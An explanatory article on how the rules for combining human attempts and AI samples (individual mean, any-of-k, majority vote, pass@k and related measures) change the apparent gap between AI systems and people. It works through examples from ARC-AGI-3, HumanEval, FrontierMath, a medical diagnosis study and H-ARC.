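# How the aggregation rule for human baselines changes AI-versus-human comparisons

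## Human baselines and the rules that produce them

A human baseline is a score for people on the same test that an AI system takes, used to judge the system's score. A model that gets 70% of a set of puzzles right has done well if people get 50% and badly if they get 95%. Claims that a model is "near human" or "superhuman" often rest on such a baseline, as Kang, Wang and colleagues note in *HumanVQA* (2026), a study of how people and models answer questions about images. They reviewed 101 papers that introduce tests of this kind and found that 52 had no human baseline and another 28 gave a human score without the number of people who took the test.

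The number of people matters because a baseline combines many attempts into one figure. An aggregation rule turns several attempts at each item into one result for that item. Suppose three people try a puzzle and one of them solves it. Their score on that puzzle could be a third (the share who succeeded), full marks (at least one person succeeded) or zero (most of them failed). The choice of rule can move a baseline by tens of points even though the answers are the same.

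### Items, attempts and solve rates

An item is one question, puzzle or task in a test, and the same test can be divided into items in more than one way. ARC-AGI-3, a test from the ARC Prize Foundation, consists of 135 small grid-based games called environments. Players get no instructions and have to work out the rules and the goal by acting. Each environment has several levels, and a player solves the environment only by finishing all of them. Stanford AIMS Lab's results page for the same games, *ARC-AGI-3*, treats each level as an item, rather than each environment. For the environment with the code name bp35, this raises the human score from 14% to at least 61%. Two of the 14 people who played it finished all nine levels, which is 14%. The ten who got furthest completed 77 levels between them, so even if the other four completed none, people completed 77 of a possible 126 levels, or 61%.

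An attempt is one try at an item by one person, or one run by an AI system, under stated limits. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) defined an attempt as a session of more than 30 actions and less than 30 minutes. Each person had one attempt at an environment and could restart the current level but not return to an earlier one. These rules affect the score. For example, a player who gave up after 20 actions had not made an attempt, and so did not count as a failure.

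An item's solve rate, p, is the share of people (or AI runs) that get it right. For bp35, with the environment as the item, p is 2/14, or about 0.14.

### The rules

The table sets out the main aggregation rules and the value each one gives to an item with solve rate p.

| Rule | What it records for an item | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Individual mean | How often one person working alone gets it right | p |
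| Any-of-k | Whether at least one of k people solves it | 1 − (1 − p)^k |
| Majority vote of three | Whether at least two of three people, without talking, give the right answer | p³ + 3p²(1 − p) |
| At-least-two of k | Whether two or more of k people solve it | 1 − (1 − p)^k − kp(1 − p)^(k−1) |
| Best individual | The result of the one person with the highest score on the whole test | No function of p |
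| Interactive committee | Whether the joint answer of people who discuss the item is right | No formula |

The formulas assume that people are drawn at random and work alone, so their results on an item are independent. Each person misses the item with probability 1 − p, and all k miss it with probability (1 − p)^k, so the any-of-k success rate is 1 − (1 − p)^k. For the majority of three, all three people are right with probability p³ and exactly two are right with probability 3p²(1 − p), which gives a total of p³ + 3p²(1 − p). This majority formula is exact when an item has only two possible answers. When there are more, the most common answer wins, even if it gets less than half of the votes.

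With three people, majority vote and the at-least-two rule have the same threshold. On larger panels, the majority threshold rises while the at-least-two threshold stays the same. If 30% of people can solve an item and ten people try it, at least two will solve it about 85% of the time, and at least six, a majority, will solve it about 5% of the time.

The best-individual baseline is the score of the one person who did best across all items. In *PsycheMME* (2026), a test of social understanding in videos, five people each answered the same 300 questions and scored between 84.3% and 86.7%, with a mean of 85.3%. The best individual scored less than two points above the mean, so choosing between these two baselines makes little difference here. The any-of-five baseline, which counts a question as correct if at least one person got it right, can't be calculated from these scores. It would stay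 near 87% if the five people mostly missed the same questions, but could reach 100% if they missed different ones.

A baseline made from the best human attempt at each task is easily confused with the best individual's results, but it can be higher. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which tests whether AI systems can build working AI agents for a business user, had two people do each task independently with an AI coding assistant. The AI system's average over three builds fell short of the stronger human attempt on most tasks. Because the stronger attempt is chosen separately for each task, it may come from different people on different tasks, and no single participant need have performed at that level throughout. This makes the rule similar to any-of-two.

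A single published baseline can also mix aggregation rules. SuperGLUE is a set of ten English-language tasks whose leaderboard has one row for human baselines. Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, traced the sources of the numbers in that row. Most are majority votes, typically among five paid workers. The figure for Word in Context, a task about word meanings, is instead an average of individual scores that ran from 79% to 82%. The row therefore compares models with a voting panel on most tasks but with the average individual on Word in Context. That average is 80%, ahead of the five best AI systems in their comparison, which reached 77.7% at most. A majority vote might have produced a human score above or below 80%, but we can't tell which from the average alone.

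No formula can derive an interactive committee's solve rate from its members' separate solve rates, because members may correct each other's mistakes or talk each other out of a right answer. Researchers have to bring the people together and score what they submit. *TeamBench* (2026), a test of coordination between agents with separate roles, does this. Its protocol compares people working solo with AI working solo, and human teams with AI teams. It reports a task's pass rate only when the rate is based on at least ten sessions.

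### One set of results, several scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a useful example for comparing the rules because ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists how many people played and how many solved each of the 25 public environments. The totals are 342 plays and 145 solves. The players came from the general population and were seeing each environment for the first time.

Two of the 14 players solved bp35. Fourteen players can form 364 different trios. The 12 who failed form 220 of these, so the other 144 include at least one solver. If one success is enough, a random trio therefore has a 39.6% chance of solving bp35. If two of the three must succeed, the trio has to include both solvers, and only 12 trios do, so the chance is 3.3%.

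In cd82, 8 of 11 players succeeded. Eleven players can form 165 different trios, and only one consists entirely of players who failed, so 164 trios (99.4%) include at least one success. Two successes and one failure occur in 84 trios, since each of the 28 pairs of successful players can be combined with any of the three who failed. Another 56 trios have three successes, so 140 of the 165 (84.8%) have at least two.

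Both calculations draw people without replacement, so nobody can appear twice in a trio. The formulas in the earlier table allow repeats and would give 37.0% and 5.5% for bp35, a difference of a couple of points with panels this small. *HAS-Bench* (2026), a test of people and AI agents working together, uses the same count of combinations to estimate pass@k for AI, the chance that at least one of k AI attempts at an item is correct.

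The same steps for all 25 environments, with a new trio for each and every environment weighted equally, give the last column below.

| Rule | bp35 (2 of 14) | cd82 (8 of 11) | All 25 environments |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than half of all players must solve it | 0% | 100% | 24% |
| Two of a random three must solve it | 3.3% | 84.8% | 42.0% |
| Individual mean | 14.3% | 72.7% | 45.1% |
| One of a random three is enough | 39.6% | 99.4% | 81.1% |
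| At least two of all players must solve it | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The human baseline on these games is 24%, 42%, 45%, 81% or 100%, depending on the aggregation rule, even though every row describes the same human play. An AI system that solved 60% of the environments would be well ahead of people under some rules and well behind them under others.

The individual mean also depends on how environments are weighted. The 45.1% figure is the average of the solve rates for 25 environments, each counted equally. Dividing all solves by all plays gives 145/342, or 42.4%. Most of the gap comes from lp85, a hard environment that 54 people played. No other environment had more than 15 players, so lp85 weighs heavily in the pooled figure.

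### Why the rules part

Subtracting p from the any-of-three formula gives p(1 − p)(2 − p). This difference is positive for every item that some people solve and others miss, so any-of-three raises the human score on all such items. The increase is largest, at about 38 points, when p is near 0.42.

If a share p of people solve an item, the majority vote of three people differs from the average individual score by p(1 − p)(2p − 1). The last factor changes sign at one half, so majority vote raises the score on items that more than half of people solve and lowers it on items that fewer than half solve. Under this formula, the shift is at most about 10 percentage points.

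The 25 environments fit this pattern. In six of them, more than half of the players succeeded; in four, exactly half did; and in the other fifteen, fewer than half did. The two-of-three rule raises five of the first six and leaves the sixth, r11l, at 100%, because all ten of its players solved it. The four at exactly one half don't change, and the other fifteen go down. The increases add 1.9 points to the average and the decreases subtract 5.0, so it falls from 45% to 42%. The any-of-three rule raises the average by 36 points because most of the environments lie in the middle range, where that rule produces the largest increases.

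The average alone is not enough to convert one kind of baseline into another. If every item on one test has a solve rate of 50%, and on a second test everyone solves the same half of the items and no one solves the rest, the individual mean is 50% on both. The any-of-three baseline is 87.5% on the first test and 50% on the second. Converting between rules requires item-by-item results, which few publications release as fully as ARC Prize did.

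The example is seriously limited because the table covers only environments that at least two people had already solved, which was the condition for entering the benchmark. The 100% in the bottom row is therefore a result of selection. The other rows come from the same set, so they don't estimate how people would do on new, unscreened games of this type either. The public environments are also easier than those the foundation keeps private.

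### What a baseline can stand for

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI models in chemistry and biology, asks developers to give whichever human summary statistics are "most appropriate". The appropriate rule depends on the claim, so no rule in the table is correct in general. Human baselines support roughly four kinds of claims.

The simplest claim is about the typical person, and it calls for the individual mean or the median person. For example, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from September 2026, reports that OpenAI's model used fewer actions than the median tested human on 96% of levels. Readers also need to know the conditions under which people were tested. Kang and colleagues averaged people's accuracy on the same image questions under different viewing conditions. Of 20 models, 13 beat people who saw each picture for 80 milliseconds, but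 only 6 beat people who read the question first and looked for as long as they wanted.

To compare an AI with the best human, a study needs the top individual from a strong field of competitors. Declerck and colleagues give two famous cases: IBM's Deep Blue against Garry Kasparov at chess, and IBM's Watson against Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter on the quiz show *Jeopardy!* The highest scorer among five paid annotators is also the best individual in a group, but beating that person provides little evidence about the limits of human skill.

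Other baselines are meant to show whether people can do a task at all. Any-of-k and the at-least-two rule suit this purpose because one or two successes are enough to prove that a human can do the task. ARC Prize's statement that people can solve 100% of ARC-AGI-3 is a claim of this type, and it is compatible with a typical player solving 45% of the public environments. Such a figure is misleading when it is read as the typical person's score. The image test V\* has a published human accuracy of 98.95%, but participants in *HumanVQA* averaged 60.6% on a sample of V\* items under the most favourable viewing conditions. The comparison is rough because the two set-ups differ in several ways, including the answer format. Kang and colleagues add that the original figure was included only to show that the task was solvable.

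The remaining kind of claim concerns what an organised group can do. The natural evidence is the performance of observed teams, but the comparison still has to specify which team. *AgentDS Technical Report* (2026) placed AI systems among the 29 teams in a data science competition. It treats the teams' work as collaboration between people and AI. GPT-4o, an old model by then, ranked 14th, near the median team, and every AI-only entry fell short of the top teams. A writer could accurately report GPT-4o's result as a draw with human teams, using the median team as the baseline, or as a clear defeat, using the top teams.

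Majority vote supports a modest version of the group claim, about people who never meet and whose answers someone else counts. Any-of-k supports the group claim only when the group can tell which member is right. Three people playing ARC-AGI-3 would know, because the game ends when one of them wins. But if three people gave different answers to an exam question and one was right, an any-of-three score would give the group credit even though its members would not know which answer was correct.

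## How AI attempts are combined: pass@k and its relatives

A language model can attempt the same item hundreds of times. Its output is partly random, so some attempts may succeed where others fail, and developers have to decide how to combine them into one score. A common choice is pass@k, which counts an item as solved if any of k attempts succeeds. This is the any-of-k rule applied to runs of a model instead of to people, and it can raise a score by just as much.

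### Estimating pass@k

Pass@k comes from research on code generation. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced Codex, an OpenAI model that writes Python programs, and HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems for testing it. The problems have an average of 7.7 unit tests each, which run a program and compare its output with the right one. A program counts as correct if it passes all the tests for its problem.

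Kulal and colleagues had already used pass@k in 2019. They generated k programs for each problem and counted the problem as solved if any of them passed. That method gives unstable results because each problem yields only a yes or a no. Chen and colleagues instead generated more programs than they needed and worked out how often a random k of them would include a correct one. Their procedure has four steps:

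1. Draw n attempts at an item, where n is at least k. Chen and colleagues used n = 200 and values of k up to 100.
2. Count the correct attempts, c.
3. Calculate 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k). Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n, and C(n − c, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts that are all wrong.
4. Average the results over all items.

Suppose a model makes ten attempts at an item and four are right. Of the 120 possible trios, 20 consist entirely of wrong attempts, so the estimate of pass@3 is 100/120, or 83.3%. The same calculation gave the any-of-three scores for people on ARC-AGI-3. With k = 1 the formula reduces to c/n, here 40%. Researchers still use this estimator, for example in *CodeForge-MA* (2026), a paper on code generation in several languages.

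The formula 1 − (1 − p)^k is correct when p is the model's true solve rate. An observed solve rate is only an estimate of p, and Chen and colleagues show that substituting it makes the result too low on average. Here, substituting the observed rate of 40% gives 78.4% instead of 83.3%.

For example, suppose a model solves an item half the time, so its true pass@2 is 75%. A researcher who draws two attempts will see no successes a quarter of the time, one success half the time and two successes a quarter of the time. The shortcut scores these outcomes as 0%, 75% and 100%, which average 62.5%. The estimator scores them as 0%, 100% and 100%, which average 75%, the true value. The shortcut is too low on average because (1 − p)^k curves upwards, so an unlucky draw raises the estimated chance of failure by more than an equally lucky draw lowers it.

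The shortcut's error can be substantial even with many samples. If a model solves an item 1% of the time, its true pass@100 is 63.4%, but the shortcut with 200 samples gives 54.7% on average. The two methods nearly agree when k is small compared with the number of samples. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example with 50 correct attempts out of 200 and reports a pass@10 of about 0.94, which is the shortcut's result. The estimator printed beside it gives 0.948.

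### Which items raise the score

Chen and colleagues published Codex's solve rates for three of the HumanEval problems. Treating those rates as exact gives the following scores.

| Problem | pass@1 | pass@10 | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add one to every number in a list | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Add up the odd numbers in even positions | 17% | 84% | 100% |
| Decode text in which groups of three letters have rotated | 0.5% | 5% | 39% |
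| Average | 36% | 63% | 80% |

Most of the increase at ten attempts comes from the middle problem. The hardest problem contributes little until Codex has 100 attempts, and even then Codex would fail to solve it more than half the time.

The score also depends on temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is. For a 679-million-parameter version of Codex, the best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. A higher temperature makes attempts more varied, which helps when one success is enough, but it lowers the quality of a typical attempt. A model's pass@1 and pass@100 scores may therefore come from different temperatures.

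### The need for a checker

As with a group of people, one right answer among k attempts helps only if a checker, such as a test suite, can pick it out. Chen and colleagues describe pass@k as the result when an oracle that knows the unit tests picks the best attempt. A programmer using autocomplete in a code editor usually has no such tests and wants to see only one suggestion.

Codex-S, a version of Codex with extra training on short standalone functions, solved 37.7% of problems with one attempt. Given 100 attempts, it produced at least one correct program for 77.5% of problems. The researchers also selected one program from the 100 without using the tests, taking the one with the highest average probability per token (a token is a word or piece of a word) according to the model. This solved 44.5%. A hundred attempts therefore added about 40 percentage points when the tests were used to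 identify a correct program, and about 7 when the model's probabilities were used instead.

Some users do have a checker. A mathematician can run candidate proofs through a proof verifier, and a programmer with a good test suite can discard the programs that fail. For these users, pass@k fairly describes what they can get from the model if they can run k attempts. A patient with ten conflicting diagnoses has no comparable way to tell which is correct. Weak checkers are a further problem, because a wrong program may pass a thin set of tests, and this becomes more likely with more attempts.

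### Other rules for the same attempts

The item with four right attempts out of ten can produce very different scores.

| Rule | What has to happen | Score for the item |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | One random attempt is right | 40% |
| pass@3 | At least one of three attempts is right | 83.3% |
| Majority vote of three | At least two of three attempts are right | 33.3% |
| Best-of-3 | A scoring model gives its highest score to a right attempt | 40% if the scores are random, 83.3% if they are perfect |
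| pass^3 | All three attempts are right | 3.3% |

The majority figure leaves out trios with three different answers, where a tie-break could add a little.

Pass^k is the chance that all k attempts are correct. For a known solve rate p, it equals p^k. Otherwise, it is estimated by C(c, k)/C(n, k), here 4/120. It suits claims about reliability, such as whether an AI agent can handle the same kind of request every day without a mistake. A model with a solve rate of 90% has a pass@10 of almost 100% and a pass^10 of 35%.

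*FrontierMath Tier 4*, from the research organisation Epoch AI, reports two runs of OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro on 48 problems from the hardest part of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's test of difficult mathematics. Each run solved six problems, or 13%, but not the same six. Together they solved eight, so pass@2 was 17%. That means both runs solved four of the same problems, so pass^2 was only 8%. The runs weren't exact repeats, since one used the ChatGPT web app and the other used Epoch AI's testing software.

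Majority vote over samples takes the model's most common answer. It needs no checker, but it needs answers that a computer can match, such as numbers or letters. Unlike pass@k, it can become less accurate with more samples. If a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 45% of the time, more samples make the vote more likely to be wrong, while pass@k approaches 100%.

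Best-of-n uses a separate scoring model to rate n attempts and submits the highest-rated one. Here, more attempts can hurt because each one is another chance for a wrong answer to be rated too highly. *Best-of-Majority* (Di, Ji and colleagues, 2025) proves that neither best-of-n nor majority vote reliably improves as the number of samples grows, and for majority vote this holds even when perfectly accurate scores weight the votes. Both proofs rely on specially constructed hard cases, so they don't establish how often real models have this problem. The paper proposes combining the two rules by keeping only the answers that appear often and then choosing among them by score.

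Their version of pass@k also separates the number of attempts a model makes from the number it submits. A model could write 1,000 solutions, use a scoring model to choose five, and get credit if any of the five is right. Someone could report this as pass@5, although the model made 1,000 attempts.

### How much a vote leaves behind

Sakai, Song and Larson (2026), in *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?*, measured the gap between majority vote and the any-of-k ceiling. They had Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, answer each question in MMLU-Pro 128 times. MMLU-Pro is a multiple-choice test with 12,032 questions and up to ten options per question. The researchers split each question's answers into 16 groups of eight and took the most common answer in each group as that group's vote.

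Researchers compared a majority vote among 16 groups, each made up of eight answers, with a method they call delegation. When the answers in a group disagree, the group passes part of its vote to other groups whose written reasoning resembles its own. The ceiling on accuracy is the share of questions on which at least one of the 16 votes was right.

| Rule | All questions | Contested questions |
|---|---|---|
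| Majority vote | 40.71% | 28.00% |
| Delegation | 42.21% | 30.24% |
| Any of the 16 votes | 44.68% | 33.93% |

The gap between the vote and the ceiling was about four points overall. It was about six points on the 8,099 contested questions, those on which no answer received 12 or more votes, and delegation closed 38% of that gap.

These gaps are much smaller than the 33 points between Codex-S's any-of-100 score and its score when one sample is chosen by probability. The tests and models differ, but the grouping also matters. Each vote reduces eight samples to one answer, so a right answer that appeared only once in a group would usually be discarded. The 44.68% is therefore not the pass@16 of single attempts, which could well be higher.

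### Guessing

On multiple-choice tests, pass@k also rewards guessing. A model that picks at random among m options has a 1/m chance of being right each time, so its pass@k is 1 − (1 − 1/m)^k.

| Options per question | pass@1 | pass@4 | pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25% | 68% | 99% |
| 10 | 10% | 34% | 81% |

On questions with four options, a model that guesses at random scores 99.0% on pass@16. A model that always answers 40% of the questions correctly and guesses on the rest scores 99.4%. Their pass@1 scores are 25% and 55%, so using 16 attempts shrinks the gap between them from 30 percentage points to 0.4. Guessing inflates an any-of-16 human baseline in the same way. It doesn't inflate a majority vote, because random guesses spread evenly over the options and the winning option is correct no more often than a single guess.

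Real models don't guess at random, and their errors tend to repeat. Sakai and colleagues measured a ceiling of 44.68%, far below the 81% that 16 independent guesses would reach on ten-option questions. But it's hard to say how many of the correct votes behind that 44.68% came from knowledge rather than luck. Pass@k is easier to interpret on questions with open answers.

### Repeated runs on FrontierMath

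Guessing is mostly not a problem on FrontierMath because its answers are typically large integers or complicated expressions. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) used repeated runs to find out how much of the benchmark the models of October 2025 could solve at all. It covers the 290 private problems in Tiers 1 to 3, which are easier than Tier 4. The main experiment consisted of 32 runs of GPT-5. Epoch AI also graded 16 runs of ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI system that can search the web.

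| Runs | GPT-5 | ChatGPT Agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | 27% |
| 2 | 35% | 34% |
| 4 | 39% | 40% |
| 8 | 43% | 45% |
| 16 | 45% | 49% |
| 32 | 46% | – |

The choice of k can change which of two AI systems looks better, even without any comparison with people. GPT-5 was slightly ahead of ChatGPT Agent with one or two runs, but ChatGPT Agent was ahead with four or more.

GPT-5's pass@k gains shrank as the number of runs grew. The first doubling added 5.4 points and the last, from 16 to 32 runs, added 1.5. Epoch AI extrapolated this decline in gains and estimated that GPT-5 would level off below 50%. Some earlier evidence had suggested that pass@k grows in proportion to the logarithm of k, so that each doubling adds the same amount and, if that held without limit, enough runs would solve every problem.

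As a check, it picked ten of the unsolved problems at random and ran GPT-5 on each another 100 times. None of the attempts succeeded. This makes it unlikely that many of the unsolved problems were only slightly too hard for 32 runs, but it doesn't prove that any particular problem was beyond GPT-5's ability. If GPT-5 had a 3% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, it would still fail all 100 attempts about one time in 20. Epoch AI gives the example of a ten-step problem in which the model gets each step right half the time. The model would need about 700 attempts for an even chance of solving it.

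Epoch AI then pooled these runs with others from several models and developers, for a total of 127. Together, the runs solved 165 of the 290 problems, or 57%, counting a problem as solved if any run solved it. That is nearly double the best single-run score, but only eight percentage points more than ChatGPT Agent reached in 16 runs. Most of the models solved the same problems. GPT-5's 32 runs added just one problem that no other run had solved, while ChatGPT Agent added 14, probably because it was the only system in the pool with web search.

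Epoch AI estimated that unlimited runs of the whole pool would reach at most 70%, a figure it describes as partly guesswork. The estimate applies only to the models of 2025. At the time, Epoch AI projected that a model would reach 70% in a single run in the first half of 2026.

According to the article, the single-run score of 29% is the relevant one for someone who wants a model to solve a problem of this kind. The pooled score of 57% is a better guide to what the next models might do reliably, since a problem that some model has solved once is a likely candidate for being solved consistently later. Comparing the 57% with one mathematician's average score would set a pool of 127 runs against a single attempt.

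### Aggregation inside a system

Some systems combine several lines of work before they submit an answer, so a score that looks like pass@1 can already include aggregation. Microsoft's MAI-DxO, which diagnoses patients in simulated cases, works this way. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) tested it on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The system starts with a two- or three-sentence summary of the case. It can then ask questions and order tests, and a separate model with the full case file supplies the findings. When the system submits its final diagnosis, another model grades it against the published one.

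In MAI-DxO, a single language model plays five doctors. The first keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diagnoses, the second chooses up to three tests per round, and the third argues against the leading diagnosis. The fourth monitors the cost of tests, and the fifth checks the output for errors. The panel then agrees on whether to ask a question, order tests or give a diagnosis. In the most accurate version, several panels work on the case separately and another panel picks the final diagnosis from their results. This resembles best-of-n, with the last panel acting as the scoring model.

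The human baseline came from 21 generalist physicians in the United States and Britain with a median of 12 years' experience. Each worked alone, with no limit on time, questions or tests. The researchers barred them from using search engines, language models or other online sources because the answers to the published cases are online.

| Who made the diagnosis | Correct |
|---|---|
| Physicians, individual mean | 19.9% |
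| Best individual physician | 41% |
| OpenAI's o3 model without the panel | 78.6% |
| MAI-DxO with o3, one panel | 81.9% |
| MAI-DxO with o3, several panels | 85.5% |

The physicians saw only the 56 most recent cases, while the AI scores cover all 304. This difference doesn't explain the gap, since the AI systems tended to do better on those 56.

*Science* published a later version of the study in October 2026. According to 字母榜's *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026), a Chinese news article, MAI-DxO was right in about 83% of the difficult cases, compared with about 36% for physicians who were allowed to look things up. The physicians' score was higher than in the earlier version, which suggests that access to references makes a large difference, though other changes between the versions may explain some of the increase.

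The headline comparison sets a simulated panel against doctors working alone. In the 2025 results, most of the AI's lead came from o3 itself, which was already almost 59 points ahead of the average physician without a panel. One panel added 3.3 points, which wasn't statistically significant, and several panels added 6.9, which was. The panel helped weaker models more, and the average gain across models from several developers was 11 points. Its main benefit for o3 was financial, as a single panel cut the average cost of tests from $7,850 to $4,735 per case.

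A comparison with a panel of physicians is missing, but part of it wouldn't require new participants. The 21 physicians made 764 diagnoses on the 56 cases, or nearly 14 per case, so the researchers could calculate how often at least one of five physicians was right. The published average isn't enough to calculate this, because it is compatible with any-of-five scores from about 20% to 67%. An any-of-five score also wouldn't show whether the group would settle on the right diagnosis.

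A direct test would need physicians who discuss each case and commit to one joint diagnosis, with the same starting summary and access to findings as the AI. The panel should include specialists, because a generalist who saw one of these cases in a hospital would probably refer the patient to one. Nori and colleagues ask whether AI systems should be compared with individual physicians or hospital-like teams. The study would also have to report the time and money each side used. Physicians working alone took an average of 11.8 minutes and spent an average of $2,963 in simulated costs per case, while the version with several AI panels spent $7,184. In *SDBench*, Nori, Daswani and colleagues provide the code for supplying findings and grading diagnoses, so other researchers could run such a test, although they would need a licence to use the journal's cases.

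## Any-of-k: one success counts for everyone

An any-of-k score for people measures how many items at least one person in the pool can solve. It doesn't measure how many any one person would get right, because the successes can come from different people. It also doesn't measure how many the group would get right answering together, unless its members can tell which answer is right.

Finding the right answers in a pool can take a lot of work. First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on research mathematics, gave ten problems to five AI systems, and thirty expert reviewers met for two days to grade the proofs. Each problem was solved by at least one system, so the any-of-five score was 100%. The best single system solved nine, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which the project also tested directly, solved seven.

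An any-of-k score also depends on who is in the pool and how large it is. Adding a person can raise the score but never lower it. Epoch AI removed a problem from its 2025 mathematics competition for people because one participant had written it. If every problem's author were in the pool, the any-of-k score would be close to 100% on almost any test, but only because authors can solve their own problems.

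### The FrontierMath competition

Epoch AI held the competition at MIT to get a human baseline for FrontierMath. About forty people took part, including exceptional mathematics undergraduates and specialists who had a graduate degree in their field or were working towards a PhD. They formed eight teams of four or five, and each team had 4.5 hours for 23 problems. The teams could search the internet and write code, but couldn't use generative AI or ask anyone outside the team. Epoch AI compared them with o4-mini-medium, an OpenAI model at its medium reasoning setting, which had one attempt per problem.

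| Who solved the problem | 23 competition problems | Reweighted by difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Average team | 19% | about 30% |
| o4-mini-medium, one attempt | 22% | about 37% |
| At least one of the eight teams | 35% | about 52% |

The model solved five problems, the average team solved between four and five, and the eight teams combined solved eight, including all five that the model solved. Epoch AI treats the model and the average team as roughly level because their scores differ by less than one problem.

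The scores also imply that the teams mostly solved the same problems. An average of 19% means about 35 correct answers across the eight teams, but those answers covered only eight of the 23 problems, so on average more than four teams solved each one. If all the problems had been equally hard and the teams' results independent, the same 19% average would have given a pooled score of 81%.

Epoch AI argues that the best human figure for these problems lies between the average and pooled scores, at around 20–30%. Seven of the problems were general enough for a strong undergraduate to attempt. The other 16 needed more advanced knowledge of topology, algebraic geometry, combinatorics or number theory, and no team had specialists in all four fields. The average therefore understates what a team with the right knowledge would do. But the pooled score is too generous to people, because they get up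 to eight attempts at a problem and o4-mini gets only one.

A matched comparison would give o4-mini eight attempts as well. The competition results don't include one, but Epoch AI pooled 20 runs of o4-mini on the 290 private problems in Tiers 1 to 3. Together the runs solved 33% of these problems, compared with 19% for a single attempt on the full benchmark. A similar increase on the competition problems would bring the model about level with the eight teams. This is only a rough guide, because the problems and the number of attempts differ.

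The format may also have held the teams back. A team that split up the work had 47 to 59 person-minutes for each problem. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, a typical problem takes a researcher in the relevant field several hours. The model needed about 5 to 20 minutes per problem, and Epoch AI thinks people would gain more than AI from extra time. The points system could have lowered the human score too. Advanced problems earned two points and general ones earned one, with a bonus point for each field in which a team solved at least one problem. A team competing for the $1,000 first prize therefore had a reason to work on hard problems even if it could have solved more of the easy ones.

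The reweighted column gives Epoch AI's estimate of how people would do on the whole benchmark. Research-level problems (Tier 3) made up 70% of the competition but only 40% of FrontierMath at the time, so Epoch AI weighted the score for each tier by that tier's share of the full benchmark. This gave an estimated human baseline of 30–50%.

Epoch AI doubts that this adjustment works. The same method predicts that o4-mini would score about 37% on the full benchmark, nearly twice its actual 19%. This may be because the competition's Tier 1 and Tier 2 problems were easy for their tiers.

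The adjustment also depends on very few problems. Tier 2 supplied three of the 23 competition problems but 40% of the full benchmark, so each Tier 2 problem is worth 13 points in the reweighted score, compared with 2.5 for a Tier 3 problem. o4-mini solved five problems, and its score of about 37% is possible only if one was from Tier 1, two from Tier 2 and two from Tier 3. The two Tier 2 problems therefore account for 27 of its 37 points. The human figures of 30% and 52% depend on the same three Tier 2 problems.

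AI systems have since passed every version of this baseline. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on Tiers 1 to 3, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 98% for that model on Tier 4, which the competition didn't cover. The comparison with people is inexact because Claude Fable 5 was tested on a corrected version of FrontierMath. The human teams worked on an earlier version, before Epoch AI released a June 2026 update that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. The teams could have lost credit for correct answers if the answer key was wrong.

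### About ten people per puzzle

Any-of-k is suited to testing whether people can do a task at all. *H-ARC* (LeGris, Vong and colleagues, 2024) used it this way on the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of grid puzzles that preceded ARC-AGI-3. Each puzzle shows a few grids before and after a hidden transformation, and the solver must apply the same transformation to a new grid.

The researchers tested 1,729 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay. Most received five random puzzles from either the 400 training puzzles or the 400 harder evaluation puzzles. They had three tries at each puzzle and learned after each try whether it was right. On average, 11.8 people completed each training puzzle and 10.3 completed each evaluation puzzle.

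The average solve rate was 76.2% on the training set and 64.2% on the evaluation set, but for 790 of the 800 puzzles (98.8%), at least one person found the solution. LeGris and colleagues explain this gap as the difference between performance and competence. The average measures how well online workers typically do at a given rate of pay, and it could change with better incentives, more time pressure or a different group of participants. They expect findings about competence, meaning whether any human can solve a puzzle, to be more durable.

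They also point out that only about ten people tried each puzzle, and that these were online workers, not AI researchers or the inventor of ARC. With 1,000 people per puzzle, or unlimited tries, someone would probably have solved some of the ten unsolved puzzles.

Dropout in the study supports part of this argument. On the evaluation set, 242 of 946 participants quit before finishing. Assuming they would have failed every puzzle they skipped lowers the average to 55.9%, and assuming they would have solved every one raises it to 68.9%. Neither assumption can lower the any-of-ten score, because an extra failure doesn't cancel someone else's success.

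The result is good evidence that at least one ordinary person can solve nearly any given ARC puzzle, but poor evidence of what any particular person can do. About a third of the evaluation participants solved every puzzle they tried, and a sixth solved none. LeGris and colleagues go beyond the competence argument by suggesting the 98.8% as a challenging goal for AI. A model that meets this goal has matched a group of about ten people who each had up to three tries, with feedback after every try.

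When the study came out, AI was behind humans under either rule. The stronger of the two AI systems compared solved 42.0% of the evaluation puzzles with two submissions. With two tries, the average person solved 60.2% of the puzzles, and 97.8% of the puzzles were solved by at least one person. The AI system was therefore 18 points behind when human scores were averaged and 56 points behind when one person's success counted for everyone.

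### Several people are not several tries

The ARC results also allow a comparison between giving one person more tries and adding more people.

| Tries per person | Average person, evaluation set | At least one of about ten people |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.8% | 95.8% |
| 2 | 60.2% | 97.8% |
| 3 | 64.2% | 98.8% |

People's success rate fell with each extra try, even though they knew their earlier answers were wrong. They solved 48% of the puzzles on the first try. After failing once, they succeeded on the second try about 24% of the time, and after failing twice, they succeeded on the third about 10% of the time.

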